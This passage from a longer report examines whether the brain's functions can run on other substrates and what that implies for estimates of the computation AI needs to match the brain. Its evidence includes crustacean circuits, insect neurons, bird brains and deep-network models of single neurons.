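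Let d be the number of units in a layer of the first network, and m the smallest number of units that any network of that design needs in that layer to do the task. If the two networks are weakly aligned at this layer and the next, and the units in use affect the result, then at least a fraction m/d of the first network's units have a match in the second. So if a task needs at least 80 units in a layer of 100, at least 80 of the 100 have a match. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that when two minimal solutions to a hard enough task are weakly aligned at the last layer, the alignment extends back through all earlier layers. They conclude that some convergence between brains and artificial networks is probably inevitable.

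The number m is the part of this theory closest to a measure of required computation, since a task that forces a network to use many units also sets a minimum size for the network. But the theorems don't give a value of m for reviewing papers or writing software, and they apply to networks with little spare capacity, which may not describe brains or commercial AI systems. They also concern what the units represent, not how much arithmetic it takes to run them. One artificial unit might do the work of a single neuron or of thousands.

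Different hardware can also lead to different designs. Cao cites the vision scientist David Marr's observation that a brain has about 10^4 times as many connections as nerve cells, whereas a conventional computer has roughly as many connections as logic gates. Marr thought that different algorithms would therefore suit each. So Shapiro's constraints give the forecaster a reason to expect the brain and a machine to need similar amounts of computation, but not a strong one. If the constraints were strict enough to rule out silicon, the forecaster could not rely on premise 1 for any machine that had to work as the brain does.

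### Kim's jade

Jaegwon Kim accepted that mental kinds can have very different realizers, but argued in a 1992 paper that such kinds are of little use to science. His example was jade, a word that covers two minerals with different chemical compositions, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose every piece of jade tested so far is green, and all of them turn out to be jadeite. We would then have no good reason to expect nephrite to be green, even though it is also jade.

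Kim held that scientific kinds depend on causal powers, and that each instance of a mental state has only the causal powers of its realizer. If human pain and octopus pain have very different realizers, "pain" covers more than one scientific kind, as "jade" does. Kim recommended separate laws for separate kinds of physical structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument by Colin Klein, who noticed that few discoveries about brittle steel also apply to brittle glass.

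Shapiro framed the problem as a dilemma. Steel and aluminium corkscrews of the same design work the same way, so they are not different realizations. A winged corkscrew and a waiter's corkscrew do work differently, but there is little to say about both except that they remove corks.

Weiskopf replies that very different mechanisms can share more than a definition. Crab eyes and mammal eyes both produce Mach bands, which does not follow from the definition of an eye. Similarly, temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas but something else in a plasma, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. Yet heat flows from hotter things to colder ones whatever they are made of. We therefore have to check case by case whether a generalization carries over from one realizer to another.

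Kim was writing about the laws of psychology, so applying his argument to how much computation tasks require is an inference from his work. When Carlsmith and Cotra wrote their reports, human brains were the only systems that could do the full range of human tasks. However many brains scientists had studied, their sample contained only one kind of system, like a sample of jade that is all jadeite. The more an AI system differs from a brain, the less anyone can infer from that sample about how much computation the system will use.

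Weiskopf's reply doesn't remove this difficulty, because resource requirements can vary even where other generalizations hold. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes about eleven times as much energy as warming a kilogram of copper by the same amount. Similarly, a functional kind could support many good laws of psychology and still have no typical computing requirement in FLOP/s.

The difficulty affects a point estimate much more than an upper bound, because only premise 4 requires an assumption about how much computation other designs need. The natural remedy is to measure how much computation artificial systems use.

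### When metabolism is part of the mechanism

Cao questions whether the laws of nature allow a chip to replace a neuron. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing the cells of somebody's brain, a few at a time, with chips that had the same inputs and outputs. He thought the person would very likely keep talking as before. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao considers what the chips would have to do. Neurons respond to many chemicals as well as to electrical signals. Some of these chemicals have two functions. ATP, for example, supplies cells with energy and carries messages between them. A neuron's activity also alters the neuron itself, which changes how it responds in future. A replacement that could do all this might have to be very like a living cell.

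Cao attributes this entanglement of metabolism and information processing to evolution. She remains a functionalist but suspects that very few materials can play the roles that define mental states. She compares a silicon brain to a green one. The colour of a brain has no function, but probably no set of green materials could do everything brain tissue does.

She makes an exception for narrow abilities, describing some artificial networks for vision, hearing and language as relatively successful alternative realizations of specific human capacities. If a machine could do all of Carlsmith's tasks by combining many such capacities, her objection would hardly affect premise 1. It would matter more if some tasks depended on the brain's chemistry and signalling working together.

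Carlsmith interviewed Cao while preparing his report, and Open Philanthropy published the notes as *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019* (2019). She explained that a digital computer only needs to register whether the voltage in a transistor is above or below a threshold, and that its designers work hard to protect it from other physical disturbances. The brain has no such protection and exploits its chemistry instead. When two proteins interact in the brain, the interaction simply happens, whereas a computer has to calculate it.

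But Cao also thought that a model containing only the dynamics that matter for a given set of cognitive tasks might need fairly little computing power, though nobody has a principled way to identify those dynamics. She mentioned the bacterium *E. coli*, a single cell whose behaviour researchers had failed to capture in a computer model despite much effort and computing power.

The conversation suggests two different effects on a forecast. If the tasks depend on chemistry that a computer has to simulate in detail, F could be far above 10^15 FLOP/s, and an upper bound based on signals between neurons would be too low. If most of the chemistry is irrelevant to the tasks, F could be modest, but researchers might take a long time to discover the right model, in which case the hardware would be ready well before the software.

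Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, offers a way to accept the importance of chemistry and keep multiple realizability. In a 2018 review that Cao quotes, she observes that living cells change constantly while the nervous system keeps doing the same things. The patterns that matter must therefore persist through these changes, as a tornado keeps its spiral shape. Chirimuuta thinks neuroscience needs "meso-level", or middle-level, descriptions because describing individual cells could obscure such patterns.

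Cao agrees that these would be valuable but is less confident that they exist. If they do, premise 2 is true, and F is the computation that a middle-level model needs, which could be far less than a molecular one needs. However, the tornado example doesn't show that a pattern can survive a change of material, because a tornado is always made of air, even if the air changes from moment to moment. A pattern that survives constant changes in living cells might still not survive a move to silicon.

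In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), Chirimuuta argues that the brain as a whole is probably not practically medium independent. A system is practically medium independent if a formal description of it accounts for all its known capacities and can feasibly be implemented in a fundamentally different material. Artificial neural networks run on silicon but reproduce only some of the capacities of the brain areas they model. A description of every molecular signal might account for all the brain's known capacities, but no computer could feasibly run it.

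Chirimuuta expects the brain to fail this test because of the way it evolved. If you signal with your arm and only two positions count, each signal carries one bit. If every angle counts, each signal can carry much more, but the receiver will make more mistakes. Digital computers work like the arm with two positions, carrying less information more reliably. Brains need a lot of energy to grow and run, so natural selection should have favoured those that used as many physical properties of their cells as possible to carry information. But the more a system relies on the particular properties of its material, the harder it is to reproduce in another. Chirimuuta thinks the brain's reliance on its material explains why it can run on about 17 watts when a large computing cluster uses about 2 megawatts.

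The argument makes it plausible that the brain uses its chemistry to process information, but it doesn't establish that performance on a particular task depends on all of that chemistry. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much detail a model can omit, and cites a highly simplified model of the cortex that performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

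Chirimuuta concludes that "human-like" artificial general intelligence is not feasible on digital hardware. By "human-like" she means that a system has the whole range of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating the brain's own algorithms. Carlsmith's tasks require neither consciousness nor the brain's algorithms. Chirimuuta allows that artificial networks may already have an "alien" form of information processing that we might want to call intelligence. Her conclusion is therefore compatible with a machine that can do every task on Carlsmith's list.

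Her argument casts doubt on using brain models to calculate F, but she doesn't quantify the problem. She suggests that somebody should estimate the resources needed to simulate both the chemical and the electrical signals in a neural circuit, to find out whether the simulation is only beyond today's energy supply or would require resources on a cosmic scale. Until then, a forecaster who accepts her argument knows that F may be too low, but not by how many orders of magnitude.

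The table compares three positions on how far the brain's functions are multiply realizable. The middle row rests on the assumption that digital computers are among the few systems that can realize those functions. Accepting Bechtel and Mundale's objection doesn't commit a forecaster to the position in the last row, because the objection covers only living things.

| Multiple realizability | F as an upper bound | F as a point estimate |
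|---|---|---|
| **Unlimited:** very different mechanisms can do what the brain does | Holds if the brain model behind F includes everything the tasks require | Weak, because very different mechanisms may have very different costs |
| **Constrained:** only a few, similar mechanisms can | Holds on the same condition | Stronger, because similar structures may need similar amounts of computation |
| **None:** only brains can | Fails. A machine might produce the same outputs by another process, but F would not limit its cost | Fails, because the machine's process would be unlike the brain's |

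## Evidence that the same function runs on different mechanisms

Evidence can partly settle how many kinds of mechanism can do the brain's work. Biologists and engineers have described many pairs of systems that do the same job with different parameters, algorithms or parts. Parameters are the adjustable quantities in a mechanism, such as the strength of a connection between two neurons. Two people use different algorithms if one multiplies numbers by long multiplication and the other by adding logarithms. A brain and a silicon chip have different parts.

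A forecaster needs examples of the same function running on different parts to support premise 1, that a computer can do the brain's tasks. Supporting premise 4, that AI built by other means will need about F, also requires knowing how much computation each system uses, which few of the experiments measured.

### A rhythm in the lobster's stomach

A circuit of about 30 neurons controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. One of its outputs, the pyloric rhythm, is a sequence of three bursts of activity that repeats about every second and a half. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) used a computer model to find out how precisely the circuit's parameters have to be set to produce this rhythm.

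Their model had three cells and seven synapses, the connections between neurons. They chose five versions of two of the cells and six of the third, and gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, starting at zero. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations (5^6 × 6^4). About 4 million, or 20%, produced the bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, they used recordings from 99 lobsters to find the normal range of 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst. Of all the simulated circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) fell within the normal range on all 15 features.

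The successful circuits varied widely. Every combination of cells could produce a realistic rhythm with some set of synapses. Six of the seven synapses could take any strength the team tried, including zero, and the seventh was almost always weak, as it is in real animals. But about 98% of the circuits failed the stricter test, so success depends on the combination of values, even though hardly any single value is essential.

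*Models Wagging the Dog* (Nowotny and Rabinovich) questioned whether a database of models could show that real circuits vary so much. Measurements in animals support a milder version of the claim. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many important parameters vary two- to sixfold between animals, whereas the synapses in the model could differ by a factor of 30 or more. Marder also found that the circuits are equivalent only within limits. Crabs with different parameters all cope well with large changes in temperature or acidity, but under extreme conditions the rhythm breaks down and the differences become apparent.

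The simulated circuits all used the same cell types and equations and differed only in their parameters, so they don't show whether another kind of mechanism would need less computation. They do give some support to premise 2, that some level of detail captures everything that matters, because they suggest that a modeller needn't copy the exact settings of any one brain.

Carlsmith suggests that somebody could produce the rhythm without modelling neurons. He says that a Hodgkin-Huxley model, a standard description of the electrical currents in one neuron, takes about 10^6 FLOP/s to run. Thirty of these would need about 3 × 10^7 FLOP/s, whereas a timer that triggered three outputs in order would need almost no computation.

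The circuit does more than keep time, however. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020), Marder explains that biological circuits move smoothly between modes of operation, as when an animal speeds up from a walk to a run. Most computer models can't do this. If a modeller reduces a neuron's eight types of ion channel to three, the model tends to jump abruptly from one behaviour to another. One hypothesis is that neurons have so many channels with overlapping functions because the overlap keeps these transitions smooth. Marder accepts some simplification, but she says nobody can tell whether a model has lost something essential without knowing what the circuit is for, which is unknown for most of the brain. So a timer might reproduce the rhythm without doing the circuit's other work, and the small amount of computation it needs is weak evidence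 of how much the full job requires.

### Multiplication in insect eyes

Locusts have a large visual neuron, the lobula giant movement detector, that responds to objects on a collision course. As an object approaches, the neuron fires faster and faster, reaches a peak and then slows down. The peak always comes a fixed time after the object reaches a certain apparent size, whatever its real size or speed. *Memristor-based biomimetic compound eye for real-time collision detection* gives a formula for the firing rate:

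f = θ′ × e^(−αθ)

Here θ is the angle the object takes up in the locust's view, θ′ is the speed at which this angle grows, and α is a constant. At first the increase in θ′ raises the firing rate. As the object fills more of the view, the exponential term shrinks and lowers the rate.

The neuron appears to do this multiplication by adding logarithms. The logarithm of f is log θ′ − αθ, so the neuron can subtract a signal for size from the logarithm of a signal for speed, then convert the result back with an exponential. In *Logarithmic Compression of Sensory Signals within the Dendritic Tree*, Jones and Gabbiani (2012) investigated where the neuron takes the logarithm. They recorded from several stages of the locust's visual system and used the recordings to simulate 2,674 inputs to a detailed model of the neuron. The logarithmic step occurred in the model's dendrites, the branches that receive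 incoming signals. This evidence is partly indirect because it comes from a simulation. *Non-Linear Neuronal Responses as an Emergent Property of Afferent Networks* instead attributes the neuron's response to the network that supplies its input.

Fruit flies' T4 neurons, which respond to bright edges moving in a particular direction, multiply in a different way. *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron* (Groschner, Malis and colleagues, 2022) found that in the dark, one of a T4 neuron's inputs holds certain channels open, which lets current leak away and weakens any excitation. An edge moving in the preferred direction switches this input off just as other inputs excite the cell. The cell's electrical resistance rises to about 147% of its starting value, so the same excitation produces a larger change in voltage. When the researchers silenced the gene for these channels,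 the neurons became less selective, and their response to edges moving 60 degrees away from the preferred direction rose from 73% of the maximum to 90%.

The locust and the fly therefore seem to use different algorithms for multiplication, although both use neurons and synapses. Engineers have also reproduced the locust's function with different parts. The artificial compound eye implements the formula in memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. In *A Looming Spatial Localization Neural Network Inspired by MLG1 Neurons*, a computer model of the locust's neuron detected collisions for vehicles.

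The locust's neuron receives about 15,000 excitatory synapses and 1,000 inhibitory ones, so a model that tracked them all would perform thousands of operations at every step, while the formula needs only a handful. But the formula takes the object's size and speed as given, and the synapses help extract them from the image. A machine that starts from the image also has to extract them, so it saves fewer operations than the difference between these two counts.

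### Rewired and damaged brains

Some philosophers think multiple realization occurs even within one brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ronald Endicott based this view on evidence that different neural structures can support the same function after injury, during development or when tasks change. Terence Horgan went further and suggested that one person's mental states might have several realizers at a single moment.

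In the best-known experiment, the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the pathway that normally carries signals from the ears. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. The ferrets could see with it, though less sharply than normal.

Polger and Shapiro reject many cases of plasticity, as they do other examples from psychology, because the abilities differ or the brains are too alike. Both objections apply to the ferrets, whose rewired vision was worse than normal and whose auditory cortex had become more like visual cortex. Aizawa agrees that the case is unclear, but thinks it is the wrong one to study. Natural selection would not have prepared ferrets for this surgery, but it would have favoured mechanisms that keep an organ working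 as its number of cells changes. Polger and Shapiro reply that they have also examined several other cases of plasticity.

Recovery from brain damage is similarly limited as evidence. If the right hemisphere takes over language after an early injury, language doesn't depend on one location. But the tissue that takes over is also cerebral cortex, with the same general types of cell, so the change is mainly in location and perhaps wiring.

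Cases of brain damage could in principle provide evidence about how much computation the brain's tasks require. If a person with half a brain did every task as well as someone with a whole one, half the brain's computation would be enough. But this would lower F only by a factor of two, which is small compared with the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s that Carlsmith finds plausible from counting events in the brain. Recovery of a single ability is weaker evidence, because the remaining tissue may do other tasks worse.

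### Birds and mammals

Crows and parrots are better evidence because they have impressive abilities and brains very unlike ours. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) compares them with chimpanzees. Crow and parrot brains weigh between 5 and 20 grams, while chimpanzee brains weigh about 400 grams. Yet ravens will turn down a small reward for a tool that will earn them a larger one the next day, and they match chimpanzees and orangutans on a standard set of cognitive tests, except for spatial skills.

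Birds also seem to solve problems in similar ways to mammals. Pigeons, like monkeys, find it harder to tell two numbers apart when the numbers are close together. Young crows go through the same stages as children in learning that hidden objects still exist, and make the same mistakes. So birds and mammals may use similar algorithms on different anatomy.

The anatomy differs most obviously in the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that mammals use for perception and reasoning. Birds have layers and columns in their sensory areas, but the area that does the work of our prefrontal cortex consists of clusters of cells without layers. Güntürkün and colleagues conclude that complex thought doesn't require a layered cortex. They also list four features that birds and mammals evolved separately and that may be "hard to replace":

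- many neurons in areas that link perception to action;
- an area that works like the prefrontal cortex;
- a dense supply of dopamine, a chemical that carries feedback about success, to the linking areas;
- working memory that depends on short, changing bursts of activity.

Research from 2025 suggests that the sensory circuits evolved separately too. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, studies embryos of chicks, mice and geckos. All three have a circuit in which one group of neurons receives sensory signals, a second combines them and a third sends the result elsewhere. But these neurons form at different times and in different regions of the embryo in chicks than in mice. The inhibitory neurons remain much alike, while the excitatory neurons have diverged in the genes they use. Bastienne Zaremba, who worked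 on a parallel study, says in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), "You can build the same circuits from different cell types."

The comparison with apes also gives a rough idea of how much the computation needed for the same function can vary. A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, the part of the brain that includes the cortex in mammals, and a chimpanzee has about 7.4 billion. If computation rose in proportion to these neurons, the chimpanzee would use about six times as much as the raven. If it rose in proportion to brain weight, the chimpanzee would use at least 20 times as much as the raven, and 40 times as much as a bird with a 10-gram brain. This difference is a reason for caution about Moravec's later method, which scaled up from the retina by volume.

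Neither ratio measures computation directly. Pigeon neurons use about a third as much energy as mammalian neurons, but nobody can convert that into FLOP/s without knowing what each neuron does. The tests also cover only part of what each animal can do. Still, the neuron counts differ by less than a factor of ten, so the birds give little reason to think a different brain design could do the same work with a thousandth of the computation.

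### Which cases pass Polger and Shapiro's test

Polger and Shapiro count a function as multiply realized only if two systems differ in a way that helps to explain how each performs it, and by more than ordinary variation. In *Bird Brains* (2017), they apply this test to hearing. They provisionally accept that birds and mammals hear in the same psychological sense, but deny that the two groups' brains differ in a relevant way. The neurons involved have similar shapes and nearly identical connections, so on this view it doesn't matter that they form layers in mammals and clusters in birds.

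Their argument relies on the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten's view that the circuits perform similar or even identical computations. They also cite evidence from 2012 that birds and mammals inherited the circuits from a common ancestor. The 2025 studies cast doubt on the shared inheritance but don't refute the main argument, since two similar circuits can belong to the same kind even if they evolved separately. The newly discovered differences between cells would matter if they changed how the circuits process sound, but comparing genes and embryos doesn't show whether they do. Experts quoted by Quanta Magazine disagree about whether the results favour Karten or his main opponent, Luis Puelles.

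The lobster circuits fail the test because they differ only in the way that individuals of one kind differ. The locust and the fruit fly are a stronger case, because the differences between their neurons explain how each one multiplies. But multiplication is a step in a larger process, and the two animals use it for different purposes, so it isn't clear that they share a psychological kind. The silicon retinas that Weiskopf describes have a good claim to pass, as does the artificial compound eye if collision detection counts as a kind. The clearest successes are therefore simple functions that engineers have copied, and critics can reasonably doubt whether any of them shows that a whole mind is multiply realizable.

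Almost all the biological cases, like Putnam's octopuses, involve neurons and synapses, so Mallatt and Feinberg (2021), in *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, defend only a "constrained" form of multiple realizability among animals. A forecaster has to look at machines for evidence about silicon.

### Artificial networks and recordings from the brain

Artificial neural networks run on chips, so their parts differ from the brain's. To test whether networks and brains still process information in similar ways, neuroscientists show the same pictures or sentences to a network and to a person or animal. They look for a weighted sum of the activity in one layer of the network that predicts the response of a neuron or brain region, then test the prediction on new pictures or sentences. This is close to what Yamins and Nayebi call weak alignment.

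The usual score is the percentage of "explainable variance" that the network predicts. A neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and no model can predict this random variation. A score of 100% means that the network predicts everything except the random variation.

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that a network optimised to recognise objects predicted about half of the explainable variance in a high-level visual area of monkeys, even though its internal connections had not been fitted to brain data. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best language models predicted nearly all of the explainable variance in some recordings of people processing sentences. In 2025, however, Abdulkadir Gokce and Schrimpf reported training more than 600 vision models under controlled conditions and finding that, as the models grew, their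 choices became more like people's but their match with recordings from the visual system levelled off. Perhaps the larger models improve by methods that are no more like the brain's, or perhaps the measure of that match can't detect further similarity.

Scores like these can also be misleading. Brain responses recorded close together in time tend to resemble each other, whatever the person is reading. If researchers choose test items at random from the same stretch of recording as the training items, a model can score well because of this resemblance alone. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined the recordings from the 2021 language study and found that, when test items were chosen this way, a simple measure of closeness in time outperformed the language models.

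Carlsmith's more general objection is that a model of a neuron might predict most of the neuron's activity but miss the part that matters. He compares this to predicting many features of a conversation, such as its common sounds, changes in volume and turns to speak, without being able to produce a meaningful sentence. The neuroscientist Stephen Baccus similarly told him that a correlation doesn't measure what a signal means. A model that is right nearly all the time may still fail in a rare but important case, such as when there is a tiger in the bushes.

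The retina is an easier test, because researchers know roughly what it does and can control what it sees. Carlsmith lists a three-layer network whose predictions correlated with the real responses of cells in a salamander's retina at more than 0.7, when the cells' own reliability was 0.8. Another network predicted 80% of the explainable variance in the responses of a primate's retina. Much simpler models have also done well. The predictions of one correlated with the real responses at 0.8, compared with 0.85 to 0.9 between repeated recordings. The experiments used different animals and images, so the scores are not directly comparable.

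However, two models that predict a cell about equally well may differ a thousandfold or more in the computation they use. Carlsmith estimates that some of the deep networks used to predict neurons need 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP/s per cell, whereas a simple "integrate-and-fire" model needs only about 10^4. The computation needed to predict a cell also doesn't show what the cell itself can do. Carlsmith points out that a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can, even though predicting the hurricane may take a supercomputer.

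Premise 1 concerns only outputs, so a forecaster can defend it without high scores of this kind. For example, a language model that writes working software shows that a chip can do that task. The scores matter more for premise 4, but like Yamins and Nayebi's theorems, they compare patterns of activity, not the number of operations that produce them.

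## Evidence that biological detail matters to function

The simplest spiking models of a neuron add up incoming signals, let the total leak away, and fire when it crosses a threshold. Real neurons and the tissue around them do much more. If the brain's tasks depend on something a simple model leaves out, we have to estimate F from a more detailed model. That doesn't always make F much larger, because some details are essential to a task but take little computation to model.

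### A deep network for one neuron

A neuron receives most of its signals on its dendrites. Simple models treat dendrites as wires that carry signals to the cell body, but dendrites can also produce their own electrical spikes. Carlsmith cites recordings from living animals in which dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. Spikes use a lot of energy, so this activity probably has some purpose.

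Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, measured a neuron's complexity by the size of the artificial network needed to imitate it. He and his collaborators, Idan Segev and Michael London, published this work in a journal in 2021. They began with a detailed simulation of a rat's pyramidal cell, the main type of excitatory neuron in the cortex. They sent random signals to its synapses for more than 200 hours of simulated time and trained networks to predict the milliseconds in which the cell would fire. The first network to meet their standard of accuracy had seven layers, each with 128 channels, and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. Other successful networks had between five and eight layers.

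Much of this depth came from NMDA receptors, which pass more current when the membrane around them is already excited. Signals that arrive close together on a dendrite can therefore strengthen one another. When the team removed the NMDA currents from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculates how much computation the seven-layer network would need. In its first layer, 128 channels each combine 1,278 inputs at 35 moments in time, which takes 5.7 million multiplications. The other six layers take 3.4 million. That makes roughly 10 million multiplications per millisecond, each with an addition, or about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, the total is about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times the 10^15 that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. If the price of computation falls tenfold every five years, the trend Moravec used in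 1974, the difference would delay a forecast by more than 30 years.

But the number of layers is a poor guide to how much computation a network needs. The network that sufficed to model the neuron without NMDA currents uses the previous 43 milliseconds of activity. If it receives the same 1,278 inputs, it needs about 7 million multiplications per millisecond, only a quarter fewer than the seven-layer network. Both networks use most of their multiplications to connect the recent history of every synapse to all 128 units. So the figure of 2 × 10^21 depends on the network's design as well as the neuron's complexity.

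The calculation also treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. Frederico Azevedo and colleagues estimated in 2009 that only about 16 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cortex. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, where the great majority are tiny granule cells with only a few inputs each. Counting only cortical neurons would reduce the total to about 3 × 10^20.

### Cheaper models of the same neuron

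Beniaguev and his colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper bound, since a smaller one might perform as well. They suggest that the bound might be fairly tight, because the same method correctly found a network with a single hidden unit for a simple model neuron.

The size of the seven-layer network turned out to be a loose upper bound on what is needed. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, designed a model with a small set of internal memories that fade at different rates. One version, which adds up the inputs on each branch of the dendrites before combining the branches, met the same standard on the same data with about 8,000 adjustable parameters. The seven-layer network has 9.2 million, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*.

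The table estimates how much computation each model would need if every parameter were used in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond. The standard is a score of 0.991, which means that if we pick one millisecond when the cell fired and one when it didn't, the model gives the first a higher spike probability 99.1% of the time.

| Model of the rat neuron | Parameters | Meets the standard | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for 10^11 cells |
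|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple leaky model | 1,280 | No (0.912) | 2.6 × 10^6 | 2.6 × 10^17 |
| Fading memories, with branches | 8,104 | Yes | 1.6 × 10^7 | 1.6 × 10^18 |
| Fading memories, without branches | 53,000 | Yes | 1.1 × 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^19 |
| Seven-layer network | 9.2 million | Yes | 1.8 × 10^10 | 1.8 × 10^21 |

A better design therefore reduced the estimate for the same neuron by a factor of more than 1,000. The model with branches needs only about six times as much computation as the simple leaky model, which fails the test. Both totals are above the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s that Carlsmith finds plausible, partly because the table includes computation for every synapse in every millisecond, while Carlsmith counts it only when a spike arrives.

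### What a branching tree can add

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave Carlsmith a general reason to expect dendrites to add little to the computation needed to model a neuron. Suppose that a model neuron without dendrites adds up 1,000 inputs, at one FLOP each, and then applies a threshold function that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead divided among ten dendritic branches, each branch adds up 100 inputs and applies its own threshold function, for 110 FLOP. The cell body then adds the ten results and applies a final function, for 20 FLOP. The total is now 1,120 FLOP, an increase of about 11%.

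Because dendrites are shaped like a tree, a neuron can't have more of these branch functions than it has inputs. In this example, dendrites could therefore multiply the computation needed by at most about 11. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted found this kind of argument persuasive, but the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann did not. Spikes that travel backwards through the dendrites also complicate the argument.

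A bigger problem is that the example counts computation for every input at every step. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs and each fires once a second, one spike arrives per millisecond on average. A model that processes inputs only when a spike arrives, at one FLOP per spike, then averages one FLOP per millisecond. Adding 100 dendritic branch functions every millisecond, at 10 FLOP each, increases its computation about 1,000-fold. Across 10^11 neurons, the total rises from 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which is still only the top of Carlsmith's range.

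The computation needed to model a neuron also depends on how accurately the model has to predict spikes. *Dendrites and Efficiency* notes that earlier work compared artificial networks with a neuron's average firing rate, not with the timing of each spike. In one such study, which Carlsmith cites, a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in a simulated pyramidal cell's response, and a one-layer network explained 82%. Neuroscientists still disagree about when exact timing matters. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts, though not all.

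### What one neuron can do

A neuron may not have the abilities of the network that imitates it, just as a hurricane doesn't have the abilities of the supercomputer that simulates it. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed testing this directly by training a neuron to do something useful, such as classify handwritten digits. If a single neuron could do a job that normally takes a large network, this would be much stronger evidence for a high F. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he was very sceptical that a neuron could do this.

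In *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?*, Jones and Kording (2020) modeled a neuron as a tree of simple artificial units that branched like dendrites. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. The model could learn to tell pairs of image types apart, and it did better when the same inputs reached several branches. This supports the idea that dendrites are useful, but the units themselves required little computation.

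Spieler and colleagues also trained the model with fading memories to add two spoken digits, but it had to be more complex for this than for imitating the rat neuron. They warn against inferring from their results what a real neuron can learn, because brains probably can't use their training method.

Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, built networks from these model neurons and asked how best to use a fixed number of parameters. The best networks fell between the extremes of many simple units and a few very complex ones. For predicting text from Wikipedia, the best network had 512 units with 15 internal memories each, or 1,024 units with 25 memories each when four times as many parameters were available. Imitating the rat neuron had taken between 10 and 20 memories.

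So complex neurons may be an efficient use of limited resources. If they are, a machine made of simpler units might need more computation than one made of brain-like units. But the experiments covered only two tasks, and we can't tell from them how large the difference would be for the tasks on Carlsmith's list.

### Human neurons

The original work used a rat neuron, and human neurons may be harder to imitate. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues trained networks of one fixed size to imitate simulations of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells. They converted the networks' errors into an index that is higher for cells that are harder to imitate. Human cells averaged 0.38 and rat cells 0.22. The index is logarithmic, so the networks made about twice as many of the errors it measures on human cells as on rat cells.

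In the study, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, the best single predictor of a cell's score was the total surface area of its dendrites, which accounted for 74% of the variation. Human synapses also raised the scores, because their NMDA receptors respond more sharply to voltage. Dolan (2026), in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, points out that the models left out some ion channels for lack of data, and that a different network would give different scores. The index suggests that an estimate based on rat neurons is too low for humans, but converting the index into FLOP/s requires knowing how much larger a network the human cells need.

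The first direct recordings from human cortical dendrites, reviewed in *Are Human Dendrites Different?* (Fişek and Häusser, 2020), similarly showed that these dendrites can produce their own spikes. Some of these spikes are strongest when the input is just above the threshold and weaker when it is greater. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, this lets a dendrite respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. A single unit of the simplest kind of artificial network can't perform this function, which computer scientists call XOR.

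A biological detail can matter to function yet take little computation to model. A model that treats dendrites as wires may miss XOR entirely, but if two inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, a computer can calculate XOR as a + b − 2ab, which takes four or five operations. Other features of human dendrites may be just as easy to summarise. *Geometrical determinant of nonlinear synaptic integration in human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Yoon, 2024) reports that the threshold at which inputs start to amplify one another depends linearly on a synapse's distance from the cell's main dendrite. Rodent neurons follow similar rules.

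### Signals outside synapses

Neurons also influence one another outside ordinary synapses. They release neuromodulators, such as dopamine, and small proteins called neuropeptides, which can spread through the tissue and change the responses of many cells. Neurons' electrical fields can also affect neighbouring neurons. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, respond to chemical signals and release their own.

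These signals can affect behaviour. In 2019 Yu Mu and colleagues put young zebrafish in a virtual environment where swimming no longer moved them forward. The fish struggled for a while and then gave up. Calcium built up in the glia as the attempts failed, and when the researchers disabled those cells, the fish kept trying for longer. In 2011 Costas Anastassiou and colleagues found that weak electrical fields could shift the timing of spikes in slices of rat brain. A model of neurons and synapses alone would leave out both effects.

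Carlsmith accepts that such processes may matter to the brain's tasks, but he thinks it plausible that they need much less computation than ordinary signalling between neurons. Many of them act slowly or affect whole groups of cells together. Some rough arithmetic shows why this helps:

- **Neuromodulators and neuropeptides:** suppose that 100 chemicals affect every neuron, and that a model updates each effect ten times a second with one FLOP. For 10^11 neurons, the cost is 10^14 FLOP/s.
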